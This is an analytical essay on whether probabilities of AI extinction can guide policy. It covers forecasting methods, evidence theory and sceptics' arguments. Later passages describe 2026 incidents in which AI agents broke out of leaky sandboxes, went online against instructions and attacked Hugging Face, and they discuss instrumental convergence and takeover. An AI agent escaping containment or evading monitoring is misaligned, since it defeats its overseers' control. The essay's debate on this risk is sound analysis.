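Someone whose argument might be wrong needs a probability for what they would believe without it, and that probability needs a basis. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters of extinction by AI are guessing and that governments shouldn't act on their guesses. If somebody announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask for evidence before taking the number seriously. Likewise, a government that restricts people's freedom should explain why, and it can't do so using a forecast that the forecaster couldn't explain. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to researchers making forecasts about extinction or to companies using them.

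### Where a probability could come from

Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to persuade a sceptic to accept a probability. A forecaster can count similar past cases, calculate the probability from a model, or rely on judgement and a good track record.

Counting works best when the past cases closely resemble the new one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which accidents it looks at, which is good enough for setting premiums. Political forecasts are less reliable. In 2015, someone forecasting whether Greece would leave the euro could have looked at failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from treaties or forced changes of currency. An event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the data don't show which one to use. This is called the reference class problem. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it affects every forecast to some degree,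 but think it is fatal here. Forecasters have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff's base rates vary widely depending on the class chosen.

A good model can make up for missing cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists can estimate how often large ones hit by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. No one has a comparable model of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it. Some researchers use the number of computations in a human brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI will need, but even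 a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people would lose control. Carlsmith multiplied probabilities for six premises, but he chose those probabilities by his own judgement rather than deriving them from a model like the one for asteroids.

Estimates based on judgement vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The participants had spent months on the exercise, but Narayanan and Kapoor read their reasons and found much the same speculation that anyone might offer in a conversation about superintelligence.

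Even an excellent record, which might justify trusting a forecaster without an explanation, can't show whether they exaggerate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Both report what they know, except that one never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, which takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, we would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the fully honest one would score better. Under another popular rule, we would need about a trillion. Saying 1% about a one-in-a-million event barely worsens a forecaster's score when the event doesn't happen, so a forecaster could overstate such risks ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing.

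The logarithmic rule also gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that forecasters with only a vague range in mind will report its upper end, which would inflate the published estimates. This argument is less convincing, because a person torn equally between 0.01% and 5% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 2.5%, as they acknowledge in a note. That average is also the right number to act on, for the same reason as in the coin-toss game, even though it may look high beside most of the values the person considered possible.

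They repeated their conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), writing that probabilities of AI risk "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". Their objection is to the evidence we have, so better theories or data could in principle answer it. They don't claim that one-off events can never have probabilities.

### The case for giving a number anyway

On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief, so it needs no reference class. The blogger Scott Alexander defends this view in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He compares a fair coin, a coin that you think favours one side although you don't know which, and an unknown process with two possible results, one of which somebody has secretly labelled "heads". In each case you should give heads a 50% chance, even though you know a lot about the fair coin and almost nothing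 about the unknown process. The 50% expresses how likely you think each result is, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence you have can ask for that separately.

Alexander also thinks that people who avoid numbers speak less clearly. An expert might call it "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050 and also "very unlikely" that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy, although the second would require overturning known physics. The expert could distinguish the two by giving probabilities such as 5% and 0.001%.

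Numbers can cause misunderstandings too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They thought this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. But if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed how much her meaning differed from theirs.

Numbers can also expose contradictions. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replies to Narayanan and Kapoor by inventing someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise the estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in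 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. The mistake helps the product manager's case, because nobody could have caught it if the person had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried".

The same reply gives an example of useful judgement about a hard case. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while published commentary ranged from firm denials to vague warnings. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that a forecast can be informative without an obvious reference class. But people have fought many wars, and political forecasters regularly find out whether they were right, so it doesn't show that anyone has this skill for extinction.

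In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) argues that the parts of an unprecedented event can have precedents. Computers already surpass people at chess and Go. Developers have already built misaligned systems, such as one that was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted it all because that was fastest. Many species have died out after a more capable one arrived. Tokson would estimate the probability of each part from its precedents and multiply the results.

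This answers the claim that we can learn nothing from history, but it moves the reference class problem into each step without solving it. We know from the system that deleted its data that training can go wrong, but we can't infer from it how often training a superintelligence would go wrong badly enough to threaten everyone. An estimate of the last step based on extinct species would also be very different from one based on how often people have lost control of a machine they could switch off.

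Bayesians also reply that people reveal their credences when they act. In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring belief by the bets a person would accept. Governments make such bets all the time. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would reliably prevent a loss of $10 trillion. A government that turns it down, and that cares only about average costs, is acting as if the chance of the loss were below 0.01%. If officials then say they can't put a number on the risk, their decision still implies an estimate, but they haven't told the public what it is.

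A choice seldom reveals an exact number, though. If the government buys the $1 billion precaution but refuses one that costs $1 trillion, we learn only that it is acting on a probability between 0.01% and 10%. It may also have refused because it doubted that the expensive precaution would work. People can also choose without stating a credence. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends proposing actions, criticising them and taking the one that best survives the criticism. But critics will often object that an action probably won't work or that it guards against something very unlikely, and both objections are judgements of probability.

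Narayanan and Kapoor themselves judge which of two probabilities is larger when they predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a sceptic could ask them for the reference class. Alexander and the others are right that everyone in this debate has credences, and people can argue about them more easily when they are stated. But stating a credence as a number doesn't improve the evidence for it, so Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that nobody has to accept it.

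### Why shared evidence may not bring agreement

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) uses Bayesian methods to argue that the probability of catastrophe from AI isn't canonical, meaning that reasonable scientific frameworks can give quite different values for it on the available evidence. Bayesians often hope that people who start with different estimates will come to agree once they see enough of the same evidence. This works for the probability of a catastrophic asteroid impact, which is canonical because routine observations of the sky push everyone's estimate towards the same figure. It fails for AI because the observations so far fit both alarming and reassuring theories.

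Suppose that on one theory AI has a 50% chance of taking control this century, and on another it has a 1% chance. Ann is 80% confident in the first theory, so her credence in a takeover is about 40%. Ben is 20% confident in it, so his is about 11%. If both theories predict the next ten years equally well, everything that happens in those years will have a likelihood ratio of one between them, so Ann and Ben will learn more about AI but still disagree by the same amount.

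People who disagree about the probability of an AI takeover can't necessarily settle it by preferring the simpler theory. Mathematicians can measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that expresses it, with each extra binary digit halving the theory's starting probability. But that length depends on the programming language. A framework built around machines that hide their goals can describe a takeover briefly, while one built around laws and institutions needs a longer description. If the second description is ten digits longer, the theory's starting probability is about a thousandth of what it is in the first framework. So even two perfect reasoners with unlimited computing power could start with very different probabilities. The difference in length can't exceed the length of the program needed to translate one framework into the other, so the essay doesn't conclude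 that any number is as good as any other.

Evidence can even push people's estimates further apart. Suppose a company releases a model that finds many unknown security flaws. Ann thinks this shows that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it, and doubles her odds of a takeover. Ben thinks the alarm it causes will lead governments to regulate AI in time, and halves his. Ann's estimate rises from 40% to 57% and Ben's falls from 11% to 6%, so the gap between them grows from 29 percentage points to more than 50.

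The essay goes too far in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't lead people to agree. That would be true only of theories that predict those years will be safe. If a theory gives powerful AI a 10% chance of taking control in each decade, humanity has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of keeping control for a thousand years, so that outcome would all but refute the theory. Less dramatic evidence also helps. The AI results of 2025, for example, favoured the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters', but they mostly concerned the speed of progress, and people who agree about speed can still disagree about what happens next.

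Another argument in the essay is that no one can ever confirm that humanity has *permanently* lost its potential, because it might recover the following day. Any rule that classifies futures based on a limited stretch of time will therefore get some of them wrong. This is a problem for estimates of permanent disempowerment, but not for estimates of whether AI will have killed everyone by 2100, a question that will have a definite answer by then.

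To remedy this, the essay proposes that opponents agree on an observable event that would come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources, and on which way that event should move their estimates. The 2023 collaboration suggests that they also need to agree on how strong the evidence would be. Blake and Yael agreed on which way METR's findings should move them, but a finding that would have alarmed Yael would barely have changed Blake's estimate.

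### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Even without opponents, a person may not know which events to assign probabilities to. Under Frank Knight's kind of uncertainty, people can at least list the possible events. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that advanced AI also involves what the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty, in which people can't conceive of all the relevant events. Standard probability theory starts from a set of distinct events that somebody can describe, although some theorists reject parts of that approach.

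Grossi applies this to the four barriers that might prevent AI from destroying humanity. Inventors have often failed to foresee what their own technology would do. They developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first wouldn't apply for a laser patent because it saw no use for lasers in telephones. There could likewise be ways of surviving AI that nobody has thought of. Grossi's fifth barrier, which halved the 6.25% risk, was a catch-all for these. If it contained four separate ways to survive, each with an even chance, the risk would fall to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that we have no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a probability or even a range, and so probably none for giving one to doom.

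A Bayesian can reply that "Will AI take control by 2100?" has only two possible answers, so we can estimate their probabilities without listing every way AI could take control. Similarly, we can estimate the chance that a car will break down this year without listing every fault it might develop. But the estimate for the car draws on many past breakdowns. For AI, we have neither a complete list of routes nor a record of similar cases.

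We also can't fall back on a neutral number, because no single probability expresses knowing nothing. Alexander thinks that somebody with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. That number comes from dividing the future into "it does" and "it doesn't" and treating the two as equally likely. If we instead divide it into "AI takes control", "people keep control of very powerful AI" and "nobody builds very powerful AI", equal probabilities give a takeover 33%. This doesn't undermine Alexander's main point, because nobody is completely ignorant about AI.

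### Ranges in place of points

One alternative is an imprecise credence, a range of probabilities where a Bayesian would use a single one. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that a model produces inaccurate information between 25% and 50%, instead of at 40%. The evaluator considers inaccurate information at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses, and no more likely than heads in one.

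A range can show how much a person knows, which a single number can't. Keynes's two urns both give a 50% chance of drawing a white ball, but someone using ranges can give 50% for the urn whose mixture is known and 0% to 100% for the one whose mixture is unknown. Kauk asked language models for a best estimate of the risk from AI, along with lower and upper bounds. Newer models gave higher upper bounds than older ones, but their lower bounds were no different and their best estimates were no higher, so the best estimates alone wouldn't have shown the change.

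The trouble with using a range of credences is that evidence can widen it. Suppose our range for a takeover runs from 1% to 50%, and we update every credence in it by Bayes' rule. We then see evidence that is three times as probable if a takeover is coming as if it is not. The lowest credence rises to about 3% and the highest to 75%, so although we have learned something, the range has grown from 49 percentage points to 72.

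If a committee's members start with every credence between 0% and 100%, the committee's range will never change. However strong the evidence is, some member will have started close enough to zero to remain unconvinced. The range that best expresses total ignorance therefore makes learning impossible. To avoid this, a person has to rule out some starting credences in advance, which takes the kind of judgement the range seemed to make unnecessary.

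### Belief and Plausibility

Evidence theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, keeps track of ignorance separately from the evidence for and against a claim. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) recommends it for debates about AI.

If you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, how strongly should you expect a star on the next roll? You know that one of the six faces has a star, so your evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which is its Belief. You can rule out only the two blank faces, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you want a probability, you might use the fraction of the faces you have seen that have stars, which is 1/3. Belief and Plausibility differ by 3/6, the share of the die you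 haven't seen. If you saw the other faces, all three numbers would become equal.

Lohn thinks that AI risk is mostly a matter of unknowns. In one study, AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The study measured that frequency, but experts still don't know how far real leaders would defer to such advice.

To apply the method, an analyst writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that there will be a catastrophe, certainty that there won't, and ignorance. For the die, the numbers are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, which leaves out ignorance.

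Two experts who both give a 25% chance of catastrophe could mean very different things. The triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] describes an expert with no ignorance and strong evidence against a catastrophe. Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] describes an expert who knows almost nothing. Belief is only 0.1% because this expert has hardly any evidence for a catastrophe, but Plausibility is 99.7% because they can't rule one out. Both would report 25%, so an official who heard only that number couldn't tell whether an expert had studied the question thoroughly or knew almost nothing about it.

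Lohn uses the same method on the sceptics and the concerned participants of 2023, whose estimates of 0.1% and 25% differed by a factor of 250. Their Belief could nevertheless have been identical:

| | For catastrophe | Against | Ignorance | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 0.05% | 99.85% |

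On these figures the two groups would agree about how strong the case for catastrophe is, but disagree about the case against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility, and the participants' explanations suggest that the groups did disagree about the case for catastrophe. The concerned group argued from past extinctions, which are evidence for catastrophe, so its Belief was probably higher than the sceptics'.

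The example also depends heavily on how Lohn turns triplets into probabilities. With the die, you could instead assume that half the unseen faces have stars, which makes the probability 5/12, or about 42%. If we split the two experts' ignorance evenly too, the one with no ignorance stays at 25%, but the one who knows almost nothing goes up to about 50%. The sceptics' probability becomes 25% and the concerned group's 50%, so the 250-fold gap shrinks to a twofold one. Lohn's formula also gives strange results when there is no evidence against something, because the slightest evidence in favour then makes it 100% probable. The triplets do show that the same probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence, but how large the hidden difference is depends on the convention used to turn triplets into probabilities.

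### Two experts, several answers

Evidence theory also has rules for combining people's views. Lohn takes two invented experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The analyst must first decide what to do with the remaining 85% and 80%. Suppose both experts are certain about those parts too, so that their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies each part of one expert's view by each part of the other's:

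- They agree on catastrophe to the degree 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
- They agree on no catastrophe to the degree 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
- They conflict to the degree 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, dividing 0.03 and 0.68 by 0.71. Belief and Plausibility then both come to 4.2%. This is lower than either expert's figure because the rule assumes they reached their views independently, and two independent reasons to expect safety are stronger than one. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives the triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], so Belief is 3% but Plausibility is 32%.

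Other assumptions about the experts give other results:

| How the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| As ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| As certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| As certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As certainty, but with only 30% trust in each expert | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| As certainty, but with only 30% trust in each expert | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

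The two experts' figures are the same throughout, but Belief ranges from 3% to 32% and Plausibility from 4.2% to 100%. The last two rows show that the choice of rule matters much less once the analyst allows for ignorance. Neither rule suits experts who have all read the same articles, as AI experts often have, because both rules would count the same evidence twice. For such experts, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works rather like an average. For the experts in the last two rows, it gives a Belief of 5.2%, between their separate figures of 4.5% and 6%.

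Lohn admits that having several methods that can produce strange and varied outcomes is an important shortcoming. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave a famous example of a strange outcome. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure that the patient has concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes a tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors allow. Yager's rule gives the tumour a Belief of 0.01% and leaves nearly everything else to ignorance, which is more sensible but not very useful for diagnosis.

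Lohn also accepts that experts asked for Belief and Plausibility would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable". They might do it less accurately than they estimate probabilities, since they have had less practice. So evidence theory doesn't overcome Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because an expert who can't justify a probability of 10% may also be unable to justify a Belief of 2%.

Lohn's practical advice avoids most of the mathematics. Officials should keep asking experts how probable a catastrophe is, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against it. The answers would show whether a low estimate comes from good evidence of safety or from a lack of evidence of danger, but they wouldn't always show officials what to do. If the Belief in a catastrophe is 0.1% and its Plausibility is 99.7%, an official still can't tell whether to pay for a precaution worth taking only if the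 probability is above 1%, and has to decide how much weight to give to what nobody knows.

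## Is it justified to dismiss the risk?

An official who can't decide how much weight to give the unknown may end up giving it none. Whether that is justified depends on the official's reason, because people who say they aren't worried about AI can mean very different things.

Some people dismiss the risk outright, believing there is none or too little to think about. The best-known example is Jensen Huang, who put the risk at 0% for the period to 2030. Others think the risk is low and explain why. A third group accepts that the risk is real but thinks something else should come first. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, for example, compared an AI that escapes from a laboratory and kills millions with a virus that does the same. "The worry is the virus," he says in Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity*.

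A person could agree with Etzioni about priorities while assigning almost any probability to the risk. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to worry more about climate change than about AI. But in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he calculates that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives on average. So even a low risk may deserve some effort.

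Headlines can make these positions hard to tell apart. The title of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, sounds like dismissal. In the interview, LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about the year's incidents with rogue agents. Neither phrase is a probability, and LeCun gives reasons that others can examine.

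### A tiny estimate is only as good as its argument

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The argument might have a flaw that nobody has noticed, so the full probability has two parts:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

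Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true.

An argument might put the risk from AI at one in a million but have a 1% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The case where the argument is sound adds 0.000001 × 0.99, or just under one in a million, to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The total is about one in 10,000, about a hundred times the argument's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

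A 1% chance of a flaw isn't unusually high. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers never get retracted. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, 20 to 40 million years, was far too low because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet.

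Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or exotic matter. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. Nobody can be that sure of their physics, so the chance of an error matters far more than that estimate.

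The safety argument for an earlier American collider put one such risk below two in a billion per year, but it had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%. Five years after that collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom reported that the argument was flawed because it treated the survival of the Earth and the stars as straightforward evidence of safety. Thomas's reply to the anthropic shadow implies that this use of the evidence was reasonable and the correction was the mistake. Either way, capable people made a mistake in reasoning about whether an experiment could destroy the Earth.

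A very low estimate can be justified if several independent arguments support it. The main safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate. If they did not evaporate, they would keep their electric charge, so the Earth would already have captured similar black holes made by cosmic rays and survived. If that was wrong too, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Sceptics about AI also have several arguments, but theirs are likely to fail together. For example, if machines become much more capable than the sceptics expect, people will probably also find them harder to switch off.

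### Why low estimates survive

The worked example depends heavily on the risk if the argument fails. This table keeps the 1% chance of a flaw and changes only that figure, first for an argument that puts the risk at one in a million and then for one that puts it at 2%:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total, starting from one in a million | Total, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1.98% |
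| 0.01% | 1 in 500,000 | 1.98% |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.99% |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 2.08% |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 2.48% |

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, even for colliders, people have very little idea how likely a catastrophe would be if the argument for safety failed. A critic who puts this probability at 1% for AI is assuming that AI would be fairly dangerous if the sceptic's argument failed, and the sceptic may not agree.

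But to keep the estimate near one in a million, the sceptic has to be very confident about that case as well. Arguments about future AI draw on history, economics and guesses about how machines will behave, so they can go wrong in more ways than a calculation in physics. If the sceptic is 80% sure of such an argument, the total stays around one in a million only if the risk would be below about one in 200,000 were the argument to fail, and showing that would take a second argument.

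Someone who starts with an estimate of 2% hardly has to change it, so the formula is a good objection to estimates near zero but not to ones that are merely low. It is an equally good objection to estimates near 100%.

When an argument puts a risk at one in a million, doubt about the argument is mostly a reason to think the risk is higher, because almost every other possible value is higher. For most estimates, the true risk could just as well be lower. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose their method turns an estimate of one in a billion into one in a million, but there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the original estimate should stand. The probability should still rise to about one in ten million.

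### "Nobody knows, so it will be fine"

Some people dismiss the danger without arguing that it is tiny. They reason that nobody can predict what AI will do, so things will be fine. Scott Alexander named this the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in a 2023 Astral Codex Ten post, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The conclusion doesn't follow, because "things will be fine" is also a prediction.

Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, whose position is more careful than that. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, and nobody can foresee AI's long-term effects. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely, and calls extinction "a distant possibility, just like every other future". He supports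 alignment research and has funded some.

Cowen's argument for going ahead with AI could be right even if AI is quite dangerous. He thinks the period of American dominance and slow technological change in which most Americans grew up is ending anyway, so people can't choose to keep things as they are. AI could bring immense benefits and help with other threats to humanity. If America waits, China may get there first, and he doesn't believe countries will cooperate.

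Alexander's criticism does apply to inferring "distant" from "unpredictable". He imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for the Earth. It would be a mistake to list a hundred things the aliens might do, such as buy uranium or convert us to their religion, and give "they kill everyone" a 1% chance because it is one item out of a hundred. The items aren't equally likely, and anyone could make the ship look safer by adding more items.

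Cowen also warns that people talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society holds together. The evidence for this is mixed at best. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration studied the subject for weeks and hardly changed their estimates.

People can admit their ignorance without committing the fallacy. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" but adds that it would be unwise to discount the fears completely. Cowen, quoted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, has "never been convinced" that AI will rise up and destroy the world. Alexander isn't convinced of that either. His estimates range from one in five to one in three, according to Pinker (2026) in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, so Alexander thinks humanity will probably survive.

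In the autumn of 2026, the show notes for Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift* listed a newer challenge from Cowen, "why don't you short the market?" Shorting means betting that prices will fall, and Cowen's point is that people who expect doom should be willing to bet on it. Share prices are a poor test, since nobody could collect the winnings after an extinction. Interest rates are a better one, and Shapira, who hosts the programme *Doom Debates*, partly concedes Cowen's point there. People who expect no future have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which should push rates up. But a 10% risk over a decade is only about 1% a year, which in a simple economic model would add about one percentage point to interest rates. Many other things can change rates by that much.

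### Blaming the engineers

Several prominent sceptics attribute the incidents of 2026 to bad engineering. LeCun says the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were supposed to be in sandboxes (isolated environments for running software), but these were "leaky and horribly designed". Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, objects to descriptions of rogue agents that scheme and escape. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes her as blaming "the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get.

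They are right about much of the cause, since OpenAI had told the agents to hack. But LeCun goes too far when he says the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do", because they were supposed to stay off the internet.

Blaming people also doesn't make the risk small, because people could lose control of AI through bad engineering. LeCun calls the incidents "totally preventable", but the Chernobyl disaster was preventable too. The risk is low only if companies take the precautions, and the sceptics' own descriptions of these companies make that hard to believe. LeCun says that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity, and Jordan blames the experiments on the dreams of Silicon Valley's "libertarian lunatics". Mitchell doesn't present the technology as harmless either. The subtitle of her June 2026 essay, listed in The Yale Review's *Melanie Mitchell*,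 refers to "dangerous unknowns" at the heart of language models.

### Would AI want power?

A better reason for a low estimate is that AI might never try to take control. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* reports that LeCun regards the urge to dominate as a biological trait that machines have no reason to share. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险* reports that the psychologist Steven Pinker likewise thinks stories of doom rest on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate.

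Gowers describes the debate as a series of layers. The first contains the objections that occur to people as soon as they hear about the risk, the second contains the standard replies, the third contains the replies to those, and so on. His main objection used to be that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us, and he now thinks he was relying on first-layer arguments.

The objection that AI would have no urge to dominate also has a standard reply, instrumental convergence. An agent without that urge may still seek power if power is useful for its task. Thorstad responds that the agent may also care about the harm it would do. Nobody has shown that capable agents in general will lack such restraint, so his response is a good reason for a lower estimate of the risk, although the agents of 2026 showed restraint only some of the time.

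### Could AI become capable enough?

LeCun also argues that language models don't understand the world. Even if he is right, this wouldn't make other kinds of AI safe, and his new company, AMI Labs, is trying to build systems that do understand the world.

Jordan calls superintelligence a science-fiction term. He says Hinton believes that we have worked out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon, and that many copies could pool what they learn and improve exponentially. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. He may be right about the brain, but the danger doesn't depend on copying it. The agents that worked together through a message board in July didn't need to resemble brains to share what they had learned.

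Pinker has argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising from animals to humans to machines. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, however hard the word is to define, just as a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though "bigger" could refer to height, weight or volume. He also cites a study in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on a typical test.

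Alexander says that Pinker doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and that newer models soon showed those doubts were wrong. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker now concedes that he underestimated both language models and how recklessly companies would release them. Progress in 2026 has therefore badly weakened the case that AI will stay below human ability.

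The other half of Pinker's argument is stronger. He points out that knowledge of the world comes only from observation and experiment. A computer can't discover how a new virus spreads just by thinking, for example. The need for experiments might slow a takeover and give people time to notice it, but it wouldn't make one impossible, because an AI could run experiments or persuade people to run them.

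Even a very capable system might find it hard to kill everyone. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as possible means. According to the Los Angeles Times, they concluded that extinction "cannot be ruled out", but that anyone attempting it would have to overcome significant constraints. These constraints are a good reason to think extinction is much less likely than takeover, but they give much less reason to doubt permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

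In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it with familiar methods such as monitoring and limits on what a system can access. The speed-up that METR has since found at Anthropic doesn't undermine their main point, because companies can invent things much faster than the rest of the economy adopts them. But OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face break-in, which gives more reason to doubt Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in monitoring.

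These arguments can justify a low estimate of the risk, perhaps a few per cent or less, for someone who finds Thorstad's point and the argument about slow adoption convincing. None of them is certain enough to justify an estimate of one in a million.

### A hundred inventions and no extinction

Some people are sceptical because they have heard such warnings before. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* describes its writer hiding under a school desk to practise for a Soviet missile attack, then hearing that a nuclear winter would cause mass famine, and later that climate change would wipe out humanity. The investment firm a16z argued in 2023 that every important new technology, including electric lighting, cars and radio, has set off a moral panic.

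Fears about electric lighting may have been silly, but the theory of nuclear winter hasn't failed a test, because nobody has fought the kind of war that was supposed to cause one. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. That is a reason to distrust both sudden alarm about AI and the calm people now feel about nuclear weapons.

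Even taken at face value, humanity's record of surviving its inventions supports a low estimate of the risk, but not dismissing it. Alexander considers the argument that none of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began has killed humanity. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). By this rule, with no extinctions in a hundred inventions, the chance that the next one kills everyone is 1 in 102, or about 1%. Lowering that estimate to one in a million would take about a million inventions without an extinction.

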